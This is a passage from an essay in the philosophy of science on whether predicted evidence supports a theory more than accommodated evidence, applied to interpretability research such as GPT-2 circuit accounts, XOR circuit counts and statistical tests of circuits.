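Here r₁ is the probability that the method is reliable if it predicted the evidence, and r₂ is the same probability if it accommodated the evidence. The probability that the hypothesis is true, given the evidence, even if the method is unreliable is d. For a random-looking sequence d is 0.5, so the advantage of prediction in the ten-toss example is 0.5 × (0.996 − 0.2), or about 0.4, which is the gap between 0.998 and 0.6. With an obvious pattern, d might be 0.99, and the advantage shrinks to 0.008. The forecaster's method is still far more likely to be reliable than the other subject's, but the hypothesis is already very probable because of the pattern, so a more reliable method adds little.

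Lange's own explanation is that theories built around known facts tend to be *arbitrary conjunctions*, while theories that predict tend to be better unified. An arbitrary conjunction is a string of claims in which evidence for one doesn't support the rest, such as "the sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number". A random-looking list of coin tosses seems to be one, so confirming the first 99 entries gives us no reason to believe the last. But when someone predicts all 99, we suspect there is "something we have not noticed that ties the sequence together", and then the first 99 do support the last.

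The eight backup heads in the indirect-object circuit fit this description. Evidence that the name mover heads copy names gives hardly any reason to include exactly those eight. By contrast, the claim that S-inhibition heads steer the name movers connects two parts of the account, so evidence about one bears on the other. A reader can see this difference from the account alone, without knowing when it was written.

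An evaluator with the full record would therefore have less need to know the order on Lange's view than on Maher's. If the record included what connected the parts, the evaluator could check that connection directly. Knowing the order would still help if a forecaster had relied on a connection she could not put into words. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, goes further against Maher. He argues that Maher's analysis reveals no scientifically significant way in which time order matters, and that it is a less well formulated version of his own view that the important question is whether the theorist needed the evidence.

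### Good aim and grounds for belief

That a theory implies a certain result is a fact of logic, which has no cause. We do need to explain why the theorist chose a theory that implies the result, out of all the theories she might have chosen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is therefore a mistake to argue for prediction on the popular ground that only a theory's truth could explain why it fits evidence that nobody built it to fit.

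Roger White based his defense of prediction on that correction. A theorist may have picked a theory that fits because she designed it to fit, or because whatever led her to the theory was reliably aimed at the truth. White compares her to an archer, whose arrow in the bull's-eye is evidence of good aim, but much weaker evidence if the archer could move the target after shooting. Similarly, a theory's success with a result is evidence that the theorist's aim is good if she did not design the theory around that result, but not if she did.

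This is close to Maher's argument, but White makes a bolder claim. He thinks prediction would keep its advantage even for an observer who had all the evidence and background knowledge available to the scientific community. The reliability of a piece of theorizing depends on things no one fully knows, such as the accuracy of instruments and the soundness of the principles scientists use to weigh evidence. Even this observer could therefore learn something about them from successful predictions.

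Interpretability supports White on this point, because a complete record of what researchers did does not necessarily show how well their method works. An evaluator might have a team's code, notebooks and every weight of the network, and still not know how often activation patching leads researchers to the right mechanism. Nainani and colleagues found that an ablation had cut the paths that mattered in their new sentences, which a reader would not have learned from a complete log of the earlier experiments.

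The order of theory and evidence may not matter in itself. Suppose a team found its circuit with a search program. An evaluator can leave ten of the team's results out of the input and run the program again. If it returns the same circuit, the program did not need those results, so they test the circuit as well as ten predictions would have, even though the team had them all along. The evaluator needs to know how the method performs on data it did not use. Having the team predict results before seeing them is one way to find out. It may be the only way when the method was a person's judgment, because the person cannot repeat the work without remembering the results.

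Barnes focuses on why someone endorses a theory rather than how they built it. Scientists often treat a respected colleague's confidence as evidence, since they cannot check everything themselves. For Barnes, a known result counts as a novel confirmation if the endorser's confidence did not rest on observing it, however the theory came about. For example, a researcher might get the idea for a circuit from patching experiments but believe it only after tracing the same steps in the weights. The patching results helped produce the account, so they are not use-novel, but they are novel in Barnes's sense because the researcher's confidence rests on the weights alone. Prediction also becomes a matter of degree, since someone who gives an account a probability of 0.9 predicts its consequences more strongly than someone who gives it 0.7.

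Barnes gives two reasons why an evaluator might prefer a scientist who predicted the data. First, the preference guards against the risk that a scientist who endorses a theory after seeing the data may have yielded to social pressure or overrated the fit. Second, even when scientists are honest and careful, a credible person who endorses a theory without the data must have background beliefs that favor it, and a successful prediction confirms those beliefs as well as the theory.

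With a full record, most of this advantage seems to disappear. The evaluator could inspect the background beliefs and work out how strongly the result supports them, and that support does not depend on whether anyone announced the result in advance. Barnes's argument is strongest for the more common kind of reader, who knows how confident the researchers are but only roughly why.

### How scientists treat predictions

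Maher also argues from the history of the periodic table. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published a table of 62 elements and described three undiscovered ones that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were skeptical of looking for patterns among the elements. But after they discovered two of the predicted elements, gallium and then scandium, they came to expect the third, germanium, which Clemens Winkler found in 1886. Maher argues that going from 62 known elements to 64 is too small a change in the evidence to explain this reversal, so the successful predictions must have convinced chemists that Mendeleev's method worked.

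Howson and Franklin, whom Hudson quotes, thought that chemists were impressed because no other plausible theory explained the elements. They imagine that Mendeleev had published his table only after the new elements were discovered, and later revealed that he had worked it out beforehand. In their view, this revelation should make no difference. Hudson answers that a predictivist can agree, provided that Mendeleev would not have used the new elements to construct the table anyway. Barnes observes that in a real historical case the evidence was either predicted or fitted after the fact, but not both. The example is therefore hard to settle, because nobody saw how chemists would have received the same table if it had come after the discovery of gallium.

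In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 492 scientists (214 natural and 278 social) and 86 philosophers. He asked them which is better evidence for a theory: known phenomena that it explains, new phenomena that it correctly predicts, or neither.

| Group | New phenomena | Both count the same | Known phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 54.7% | 33.6% | 11.7% |
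| Social scientists | 36.4% | 42.5% | 21.1% |
| Philosophers | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.8% |

A small majority of natural scientists therefore favored prediction, while most social scientists did not. Schindler recruited participants largely through email lists and social media, and he acknowledges that those who replied may be unusually interested in such questions. He also asked about new phenomena, so his survey did not measure what scientists think of known facts that a theorist did not use to build a theory. Respondents also could not indicate whether they held the strong or the weak form of predictivism.

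### Two teams with the same circuit account

Suppose two teams publish identical accounts of how GPT-2 small handles indirect objects. Both report the same ten experiments, in which they removed various sets of attention heads and recorded whether the model still preferred the correct name. The model stopped preferring it in about half of the experiments, and simple extrapolation would have predicted the results no better than guessing. The forecasting team published its account and all ten forecasts before running the experiments, while the fitting team ran them first and then wrote an account that matched the results.

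A reader who has seen only the forecasting team's paper, and who gave its method a 0.2 chance of being reliable, can raise that probability to 0.996. For a reader who has seen only the fitting team's paper, the probability stays at 0.2, at least if any team could have found an account to match. But a reader who has seen both papers cannot consistently give the same account two different probabilities. The successful forecasts support the account wherever it appears, including in the fitting team's paper.

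The reader still has a reason to treat the teams differently when each publishes an account of another task, because only the forecasting team has shown that it can predict what removing heads will do. The fitting team deserves a little more trust than before, because it found an account that now looks good, but how much more depends on how many other accounts would have matched the ten results.

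The figure of 0.996 also needs careful interpretation, because a method can reliably forecast outputs without reliably finding the mechanism. Suppose the initial 0.2 is split equally between the possibility that the method finds the true mechanism and the possibility that it only forecasts well. Ten correct forecasts nearly rule out guessing and raise each possibility from 0.1 to about 0.498. More forecasts of the same kind could not distinguish between them. That would require an experiment for which the true mechanism and the alternative explanation predict different results.

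If both teams share their notebooks and code, the reader can see how much the ten results shaped the fitting team's account, and may be able to repeat that team's search without those results. Often it is even easier to choose ten new sets of heads, work out what the account implies for each, and run the model. The result applies equally to both papers because they give the same account. Whether a team had the account before the results matters most to readers who can do none of this, such as an outside assessor who has the papers but no access to the model.

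## How freedom in fitting weakens accounts built afterward

In the example of the two teams, the fitting team's success is evidence about its method only if few other accounts would have matched the ten results. That number depends on how much freedom the team had in building its account. A wrong theory will often fail to fit known results if the theorist has few choices to make, but a theorist with many choices can nearly always find some theory that fits.

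### Overfitting

Statisticians call the danger *overfitting*. Suppose someone takes ten measurements of a quantity that rises steadily over time. Each measurement contains some error, so the points will not lie exactly on a line. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through every point, but only by bending to follow the errors. New measurements will contain different errors, so a straight line that narrowly misses most of the ten points will usually predict the new ones better.

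In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data from how well it fits the old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula:

Estimated predictive accuracy of M = log P(Data | L(M)) − k

M is a family of curves, such as all straight lines. L(M) is the member of the family that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters, which is 2 for a straight line (slope and intercept).

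Akaike's criterion subtracts k because each adjustable parameter makes the fit look better than it is. Under Akaike's assumptions, adjusting one parameter to the data raises the log probability of those data about half a unit above what the true curve would give, because the parameter fits some of the error. On a new data set of the same size, the same adjustment puts the log probability about half a unit below what the true curve would give. The fit therefore overstates predictive accuracy by about one unit per parameter.

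Suppose the best straight line, with two parameters, gives the ten measurements a log probability of −14, and the best cubic, with four, gives them −13. The cubic makes the data about 2.7 times as probable, but subtracting the number of parameters gives the line a score of −16 and the cubic −17, so we should expect the line to predict better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for an explanation that is hard to vary has the same form, fit minus complexity, but doesn't specify how to measure complexity.

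### Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use overfitting to explain when prediction matters. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting. In their example, two scientists independently collect the same data. Penny Predictor proposes her theory after looking at only the first part, and it then predicts the rest very accurately. Annie Accommodator looks at all the data before she proposes hers. Hitchcock and Sober ask whether Penny's theory will predict future data better.

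Sometimes Penny's success carries no extra weight. If she and Annie propose the same theory, it will make the same forecasts whoever proposed it. If they propose different theories and we can compute the Akaike score of each, we should prefer the one with the higher score, since the score already accounts for overfitting.

Penny's success does matter when we do not know which theories the two proposed or how they arrived at them. Annie's good fit might come from a sound theory or from one with far too many parameters, and we cannot tell which from the fit alone. An overfitted curve would probably have failed on the data Penny had not seen, so her success is evidence that she did not overfit the first part of the data. Hitchcock and Sober therefore defend a local form of predictivism, which holds only in some situations. They take no position on how often each situation arises in science.

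Accommodation can also be harmless when there is very little to adjust. Douglas and Magnus retell an example in which a woman named Marsha measures her desk at almost exactly 150 centimeters and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimeters wide. She based this hypothesis entirely on the measurement, but nobody would trust it more if she had guessed the width first.

Douglas and Magnus doubt that the Akaike score can fully replace prediction. The formula depends on assumptions that calculating the score does not test, and a successful prediction gives some assurance that they hold. Another difficulty is the *subfamily problem*. A polynomial with ten coefficients has ten adjustable parameters, but someone could write nine of the fitted values into the model's definition and claim that only one parameter is adjustable. No formal rule determines when this is legitimate.

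It is also unclear how many adjustable parameters a circuit has. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues included 26 of them in the indirect-object circuit. A reader could count no adjustable parameters in the finished circuit, because the paper lists the heads, or could count a yes-or-no choice for each of the 144 heads, which allows about 2 × 10⁴³ different circuits. The penalty for complexity depends on the count, and neither count is obviously right.

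Douglas and Magnus add that explanations and theories have no formal measure like Akaike's. A reader of a circuit paper can usually see the finished account but cannot compute how badly it overfits. Even though this reader knows exactly what the theory is, their position is close to the one in which Hitchcock and Sober give Penny's success extra weight.

### Data that set a free parameter

John Worrall, whose version of use-novelty depends on whether a theorist needed the evidence, explains the weakness of accommodation in a different way. He divides a theory into a core claim and more specific claims that fill in what the core leaves open. For example, the core claim of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, which does not fix the wavelength of any particular color. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp by shining it through two slits and measuring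 the pattern of bright and dark fringes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall holds that the fringes then give only *conditional confirmation*. They support the specific theory, that sodium light is a wave of this length, only if something else supports the core claim that light is a wave. By themselves, they typically provide no evidence for the core claim. But once we have used the fringes to fix the wavelength, the theory makes a definite prediction about light passing through a single slit. If that prediction succeeds, it supports both the specific theory and the core claim without that condition.

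The probability of the specific version is the probability of the core multiplied by the probability that the parameter has this value if the core is true:

P(specific version | E) = P(core | E) × P(this value | core and E)

Suppose the core has a probability of 0.3 and the parameter has 20 equally likely values, so each specific version starts at 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The evidence then rules out all but one value, but this evidence was equally likely whether the core is true or false. The core's probability therefore stays at 0.3, while the probability of the remaining value given the core rises from 0.05 to 1. The version with that value rises twentyfold, from 0.015 to 0.3, but more evidence of the same kind could not raise it further.

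For the indirect-object circuit, the core claim might be that some small group of heads finds the repeated name and suppresses it, and the free parameter is which heads these are. Insofar as patching experiments only select the heads, they support the finished circuit only if the model uses such a procedure at all. But if patching had shown hundreds of components with small and similar effects, that would have counted against the core claim. The patching results therefore also support the core claim, to the extent that they could have turned out that way.

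### The choices in building a circuit account

Researchers make at least five choices when they build a circuit account, and each can change which account they end up with.

They choose the prompts. Since different templates can lead to different circuits, a researcher who tries several may have several circuits to choose from.

Researchers also choose how to measure success. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference between two names. Others count how often the circuit and the full model give the same answer, or compare the probabilities they assign to every possible answer. These measures can give different results, because a circuit may match the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" but not its probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary.

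Researchers also choose the type of ablation, which can replace a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on one particular sentence. This choice determines what information still reaches the circuit, and it caused the excessive score that Nainani and colleagues found.

The fourth choice is the threshold for how large an effect a component must have to be included in the circuit. A lower threshold makes the circuit larger, so it reproduces the model's behavior more easily but is harder to understand. Wang and colleagues called their selection of backup heads arbitrary.

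Finally, researchers give each part a verbal label. "Copies names" and "copies whatever it attends to" are different claims about a head, but they imply the same behavior on sentences where the head attends only to names. The label often determines what a reader expects on new inputs, and it may be the choice the experiments constrain least.

A team choosing among five sets of prompts, four measures of success, two types of ablation, five thresholds and five sets of labels has 1,000 possible combinations. Many would produce nearly the same account, and no team would try them all. But a team that changes one choice at a time until the results look clear may try quite a few without keeping count, and report only the last.

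### Searching through wrong candidates

Suppose a team considers 1,000 wrong accounts, each with a 2% chance of passing a test. On average, 20 of them pass. If the team had chosen a single account before the test, its passing would have been good evidence for it, because a wrong account would probably have failed. But if the 1,000 accounts pass or fail independently, at least one is almost certain to pass, so finding one that passes is hardly any evidence that it is true.

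The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses a similar example, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1959. A study compared many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting and adjustment to school. It found several high correlations, but it had examined so many pairs that some were likely to appear by chance. Mayo holds that a correlation selected this way has not passed a *severe test*, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

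A fresh test can remove most of the accidental successes. If it is as hard as the first test and independent of it, each of the 20 wrong accounts again has a 2% chance of passing, so on average 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 survive. After such a large search, there is still about a 33% chance that at least one wrong account passes both tests by luck.

Now suppose that the true account is also among the candidates and is certain to pass both tests. If all 1,001 accounts seem equally likely at first, each has about a 0.1% chance of being the true one. An account chosen at random from those that pass the first test has about a 5% chance. This is about 50 times as high, but the account is still probably wrong. For an account chosen at random from those that also pass an independent second test, the chance is about 82%.

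The calculation changes if the tests are correlated, that is, if a wrong account that passed the first is more likely than others to pass the second. The next table keeps the first test the same and varies only the chance that such an account passes the second. The last column assumes that the candidates pass or fail independently.

| Chance that a wrong account which passed the first test also passes the second | Wrong accounts left, on average | Chance that a randomly chosen survivor is the true account |
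|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent tests) | 0.4 | 82% |
| 10% | 2 | 43% |
| 50% | 10 | 10% |
| 100% | 20 | 5% |

If each of the 20 wrong accounts that passed the first test has a 50% chance of passing the second, about ten remain. If they are certain to pass, all 20 remain. A second test that uses new sentences from the original template will often be close to the latter case.

A researcher can guard against this by choosing a second test that does not share the weaknesses of the first. Fixing the account before the second test prevents the researcher from searching the candidates again once the new results are known, but it does not make the second test more independent of the first.

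### Counting the explanations of a small network

The 1,000 candidates were hypothetical, but researchers can count the real ones in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) asked whether the tests that interpretability researchers use single out one explanation. Explanations are *non-identifiable* when several incompatible ones pass the same tests equally well.

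They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network can compute XOR by combining simpler operations, such as AND and OR, in various ways. To explain the network, a researcher has to say which operations it combines and which neurons carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether it still gave the right answers on the validation data. Of these circuits, 85 made no errors. For each one, they looked for interpretations, which assign every neuron a logical operation that always matches its activity. They found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. This is an undercount, because it leaves out interpretations in which several neurons together carry out one operation.

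They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. To test each possible placement, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. A perfect score means the outputs agreed after every possible intervention of this kind. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, with 159 different placements left after the researchers discarded redundant ones.

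Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Philosophers often accept several explanations of one phenomenon when they answer different questions or work at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled out both possibilities by fixing the behavior to explain and the way of simplifying the network.

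They repeated the experiment on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations grew from 38 to about 910,000 when they looked for circuits first, and from 8 to about 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding operations beyond about four did not reduce it further. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

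These networks are tiny compared with GPT-2 small, and an exhaustive count is impossible in large models. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least that many. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why. That seems fair, although we cannot tell from the results how many accounts of a language model would pass a demanding set of tests.

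Prediction alone does not solve this problem. Someone who wrote down any one of the 45,543 interpreted circuits in advance could use it to correctly predict the network's answer to every ordinary XOR input, so these predictions would not distinguish between the circuits. They would rule out only accounts that get XOR wrong, which a search for perfect circuits has already excluded.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that having many explanations does not matter if each one lets us predict and control the network. This reply works for someone who needs predictions only in the range where the explanations agree. Outside that range the explanations may disagree, and then the predictions depend on which one a researcher picked.

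### Two accounts of group operations

Researchers have also published conflicting explanations without looking for conflicts. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into an element of the same set. For example, the 120 ways to reorder five objects form a group whose rule is to apply one reordering and then another. Researchers have trained small networks to take two elements of a group and output their combination.

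In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks as turning each element into a matrix, multiplying the matrices, and reading the answer from the product. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues gave an explanation based on *cosets*, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, both explanations appeared valid, but the two mechanisms are inconsistent with each other. They warn that without agreed criteria for choosing between such explanations, researchers may suspend judgment or follow their own preferences.

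Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi, pointed out the conflict later in 2024 and re-examined the networks. They found structure that the earlier explanations had missed and offered a more complete description as a step toward unifying those explanations. They also used this description to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of many of the networks, a formal check that does not depend on when the explanation was proposed.

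If this fuller description is right, each earlier team had found part of the mechanism, and its tests did not reveal what was missing. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence of arbitrary choice than the XOR counts, because it led to a better explanation rather than a permanent tie. It does suggest that a careful team can find good support for an account without knowing that a rival would do about as well.

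### An interpretability illusion

Freedom in fitting can also lead researchers to a part of the network that does not do what their intervention suggests. A well-known dispute about this concerns Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method that looks for where a network represents a variable of a proposed algorithm. The variable may be spread over several neurons, so DAS searches for a combination of their activities, called a direction. It adjusts the direction in many small steps until patching along it changes the network's behavior as the algorithm implies.

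In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that this can produce an *interpretability illusion*. As Méloux and colleagues describe the dispute, the concern was that the intervention may activate a *dormant pathway*, a route through the network that can affect the output but normally plays no part in the behavior. The resulting explanation would then misrepresent the mechanism.

An example with two neurons shows how this could happen. Suppose the first has activity 1 when a sentence has some feature and −1 when it does not, but nothing later in the network uses that activity. The second always has activity 0 on ordinary sentences, but any activity it did have would be added to the output. The network gets its information about the feature by another route.

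Patching either neuron alone does not change the output, because the first neuron has no effect on it and the second has the same value on every sentence. The two neurons' activities are (−1, 0) on a sentence without the feature and (1, 0) on a sentence with it. Patching the value from the second sentence into the first, along the direction that weights the two neurons equally, changes only the part of the activity that lies along that direction, and the result is (0, 1). The second neuron is now active and the output goes up by 1, as if the network had detected the feature.

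Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the network stores the feature in the combined direction and reads it from there. DAS would tend to find this direction because it selects directions by the effect of patching them. Patching this direction has the expected effect, but through a pathway the network never uses on ordinary sentences.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing among other things that explanations found with DAS remain useful because researchers can still use them to predict and manipulate the network's behavior. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once researchers make clear what they want from an explanation.

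The reply is reasonable if the aim is to control the output, since patching along the combined direction does control it in the example. But it does not show that the network normally uses that direction. Placing the feature in these two neurons also implies that replacing their activities with their averages will make the network do worse. In the example, performance on ordinary sentences would not change, because nothing downstream uses the first neuron and the second is already constant. The ablation would reveal this, but a search that only rewards successful patching would not.

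### Tests that every rival passes

Experiments described on an online forum in 2026 show how hard it can be to find a test that separates rival circuits. The researchers trained small networks like those of Méloux and colleagues and again found several circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to decide which of the two best candidates better explained the full network.

The researchers first compared only inputs and outputs. The candidates agreed with the network on the four possible pairs of zeros and ones, so the researchers added random noise to the inputs and then tried values far outside the usual range, such as 10 in place of 1. Neither change clearly favored one candidate. The researchers also trained a version of the network without noise. Its leading candidates agreed on the original four pairs but behaved very differently on unusual inputs. There was still no clear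 winner, because one candidate did better on noisy inputs and another on extreme ones.

Next the researchers changed the activity of neurons in a candidate circuit, made the same change in the full original network, and compared the effects. They also changed neurons outside the circuit, which should have made little difference if the circuit was a complete explanation. They ran both tests with normal activity values and again with extreme ones.

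| Intervention | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons inside the circuit | One candidate matched the network slightly better | Most candidates passed |
| Neurons outside the circuit | Both leading candidates passed | All candidates failed |

The test with extreme values inside the circuit was probably easy to pass, even though it was further than the other test from anything the researchers used to find the circuits. These networks pass each neuron's input through the function tanh, which flattens out for large values. The tanh of 3 is about 0.995 and the tanh of 30 is almost exactly 1, so very different large inputs produce nearly the same result. The researchers think most candidates probably passed because the intervention pushed all of them into this flat region, where differences in their structure no longer mattered.

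If two accounts A and B both imply a result with the same probability, observing it leaves their relative standing unchanged:

P(A | result) / P(B | result) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(result | A) / P(result | B)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is 1 whenever both accounts were equally likely to pass, whether each was certain to pass (1/1) or had a 30% chance (0.3/0.3). The result then gives no reason to prefer A to B, however new or surprising it is. It may still count against a third account that implied a different result. But if every remaining rival passes, the test adds nothing to the case for any of them, as in the search example when all 20 wrong accounts pass again.

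Every candidate fails under extreme changes outside the circuit, so these failures do not help to choose between them either. They do suggest that none of the circuits is complete under those conditions, because neurons that each circuit leaves out can still change the network's answer.

The same candidate scored highest when the researchers averaged the four scores, but they considered its lead too small to be conclusive. Averaging is also another choice about how to measure success. Most of the useful difference between the two leading candidates came from the test with normal values inside the circuit, the only intervention on which they clearly behaved differently.

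## When an account built afterward is still well supported

Some philosophers have held that a theory gets no support from evidence its author built it to fit, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the *null support thesis*. Ronald Giere defended it in 1984 by arguing that facts used to construct a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting" it. If he were right, none of the patching results that researchers used to assemble the indirect-object circuit would count in its favor.

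### An urn and a class average

Colin Howson answered with an example. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown numbers. Someone draws a ticket, notes its color and puts it back, and does this 1,000 times. If 620 of the draws are black, the natural hypothesis is that 62% of the tickets are black, give or take about 3 percentage points. This hypothesis is built from the draws, and by ordinary statistical standards the draws support it very well. If only half the tickets were black, a count as high as 620 would almost never occur.

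Howson also thought that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome. A particular fact either contradicts a hypothesis or does not, so it makes no sense to ask what chance that fact had of contradicting it. But the experiment could have turned out differently, and 400 black draws would have contradicted the 62% figure.

The urn estimate depends on the background theory that every draw is independent and has the same probability of being black. Once we accept this theory, only that probability is unknown, and we can estimate it from the draws. In Worrall's terms, the core claim already has support, so conditional confirmation is enough. If someone were adding tickets between draws, the estimate might be far off even though it matched the record perfectly.

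In a simpler example from Deborah Mayo, a teacher averages the test scores of every student in a class, gets 1,150, and claims that this is the class average. The teacher would have reached a claim that fit the scores whatever they were, but this claim would not have fit if it were false. If the true average were 1,100, the scores could not have averaged 1,150.

Mayo concludes that Giere's argument confuses two meanings of "fits no matter what". One is that we would get a fit whatever the data were, which is harmless. The other is that we would get a fit even if the claim were false, which makes the test worthless. The teacher's method would produce a fitting claim whatever the data were, but the claim would not fit if it were false, so it passes a maximally severe test on the same data that produced it. A long search for correlations would also produce a fit whatever the data were, but it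 would probably find something even if none of the correlations were real.

The class average is an easy case because the claim covers only the students on the list. A claim about next year's class would go beyond the data, and the teacher would need some reason to think the two classes are similar. Most circuit accounts go beyond their data in this way, since researchers build them from some prompts and apply them to others.

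Mayo extends her point to explanations for discarding unfavorable data. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to check Einstein's prediction that the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of results, from Brazil and the island of Príncipe, supported him. A third, also from Brazil, did not, and the astronomers discarded it after deciding that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They arrived at that explanation because of the bad result, but Mayo argues that it passed a severe test of its own. Hudson disputes the history and thinks that building a hypothesis to fit the evidence gives at least an initial reason for suspicion. A circuit researcher who blames a failed test on the ablation is in a similar position. Nainani and colleagues could identify the particular paths their ablation had cut, which is much better than just saying that ablations are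 unreliable.

### How far the objections to accommodation reach

Syrjänen argued in 2023 that the known problems of accommodation do not establish a general advantage for prediction. These problems include overfitting and searching through candidate explanations without counting how many were tried. Peter Lipton described another, *fudging*, in which a scientist bends a theory to cover an awkward fact. For example, the phlogiston theory held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When it turned out that some things gain weight as they burn, the theory's supporters proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

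An author can accommodate evidence without committing any of these faults. The urn estimate has one adjustable number, involves no search and doesn't distort a theory to fit the data. A reader who can inspect a theory may also spot the fault directly, as most people can with negative weight. Lipton replies that scientists are imperfect judges of whether their own repairs fit the rest of a theory, so it helps to know that they had a fact to accommodate. This is a good reason for caution about an account that nobody else has examined, but a much weaker one once other people have tested it.

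Finnur Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation can have an advantage, because accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. Someone who has publicly forecast a result has a motive to make the data agree, whereas someone who already has the data can change the theory instead. Suppose an honest experiment gives a certain result with probability 0.9 if an account is true and 0.2 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If there is a 10% chance that the forecaster would fake the result when the experiment didn't produce it, the probabilities of seeing it reported become 0.91 and 0.28, and the ratio falls to 3.25.

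This is a drawback, but it has to be weighed against the freedom accommodation gives researchers to adjust their account, and it matters less when the evidence is easy to reproduce. Anyone can download GPT-2 small and repeat an ablation, so a fabricated result that people cared about probably wouldn't last.

The dispute also has a practical side in climate science. Researchers cannot calculate some quantities in climate models from basic physics, including some that describe clouds, so they set them partly by comparing the model with past records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued in 2013 that predictivism fails for climate models, while Mathias Frisch held in 2015 that the field displays a weak form of it. Suppose one model can match the last century's temperatures at some setting of these quantities, and another cannot match them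 at any setting. Researchers can then use the same record to choose the first model's setting and as evidence against the second model. A weak predictivist can accept this and still want to test the first model against a record the modelers did not use, in case they tuned it too closely to the one they did.

### What could serve as the urn for a network

Interpretability researchers can rerun a network as often as they like, which climate researchers cannot do with the last century. Unlike Howson's experimenter, they also have no background theory about how the data arise that they could doubt, because the weights fix every output.

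Some claims about a network's weights can be confirmed by calculation alone, even if researchers made them after examining the weights. For example, if someone multiplies two of GPT-2 small's matrices and reports the largest entry in the product, repeating the multiplication shows whether the report is true. Testing the claim "This head copies names" also requires deciding how much copying is enough and on which inputs.

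Once researchers have decided on a claim, they can test it in two ways. They can use a random sample of inputs to estimate how well a circuit does, or they can cover every input if there are few enough or if they can find a shortcut.

### Testing circuits on samples

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use the sampling approach in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat a circuit as a list of connections (edges) between components and test it against three requirements. None of the tests uses information about how or when anyone found the circuit.

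*Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt from the task. Shi and colleagues chose a tolerance that allows the circuit to do better on 40% to 60% of prompts. A circuit that nearly always does slightly worse than the model fails, even if the average gap is tiny.

*Independence* requires that nothing relevant to the task remain once the circuit is removed. The researchers remove the circuit, score the rest of the model, and check whether those scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts. If the rest of the model still does better on the prompts where the full model scores well, it has kept some of the relevant information.

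*Minimality* requires that the circuit have no unnecessary edges. To estimate how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and remove one of its edges. They repeat this up to 10,000 times. Removing a genuine edge should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals do. In a circuit with many edges, some would fail by chance, so the researchers require stronger evidence before calling any single edge unnecessary.

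The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. Two were synthetic, meaning that engineers had compiled a known program into the weights, so the right circuit was not in doubt.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: reverse a sequence | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Synthetic: compute the proportion of a symbol | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction: continue a phrase that appeared earlier | Failed | Passed | Passed |
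| Docstring: name the next variable in a description of code | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than: complete a range of years with a later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models, and the two circuits in GPT-2 small, indirect-object and greater-than, failed every test. But these two are still far from arbitrary, since both reproduced the model's behavior significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little loss. These results suggest that both circuits contain important parts of the model, but include too much and still miss something.

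A pass needs more careful interpretation because the equivalence and independence tests presume that a circuit meets the requirement unless the data show otherwise. A test with too few prompts could therefore pass a poor circuit. For example, a circuit that beats the model only 30% of the time would win on three of ten prompts on average, which is too close to an even split for the test to reject it. By Mayo's standard, a pass is evidence for a circuit only if a bad circuit would probably have failed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a bad circuit.

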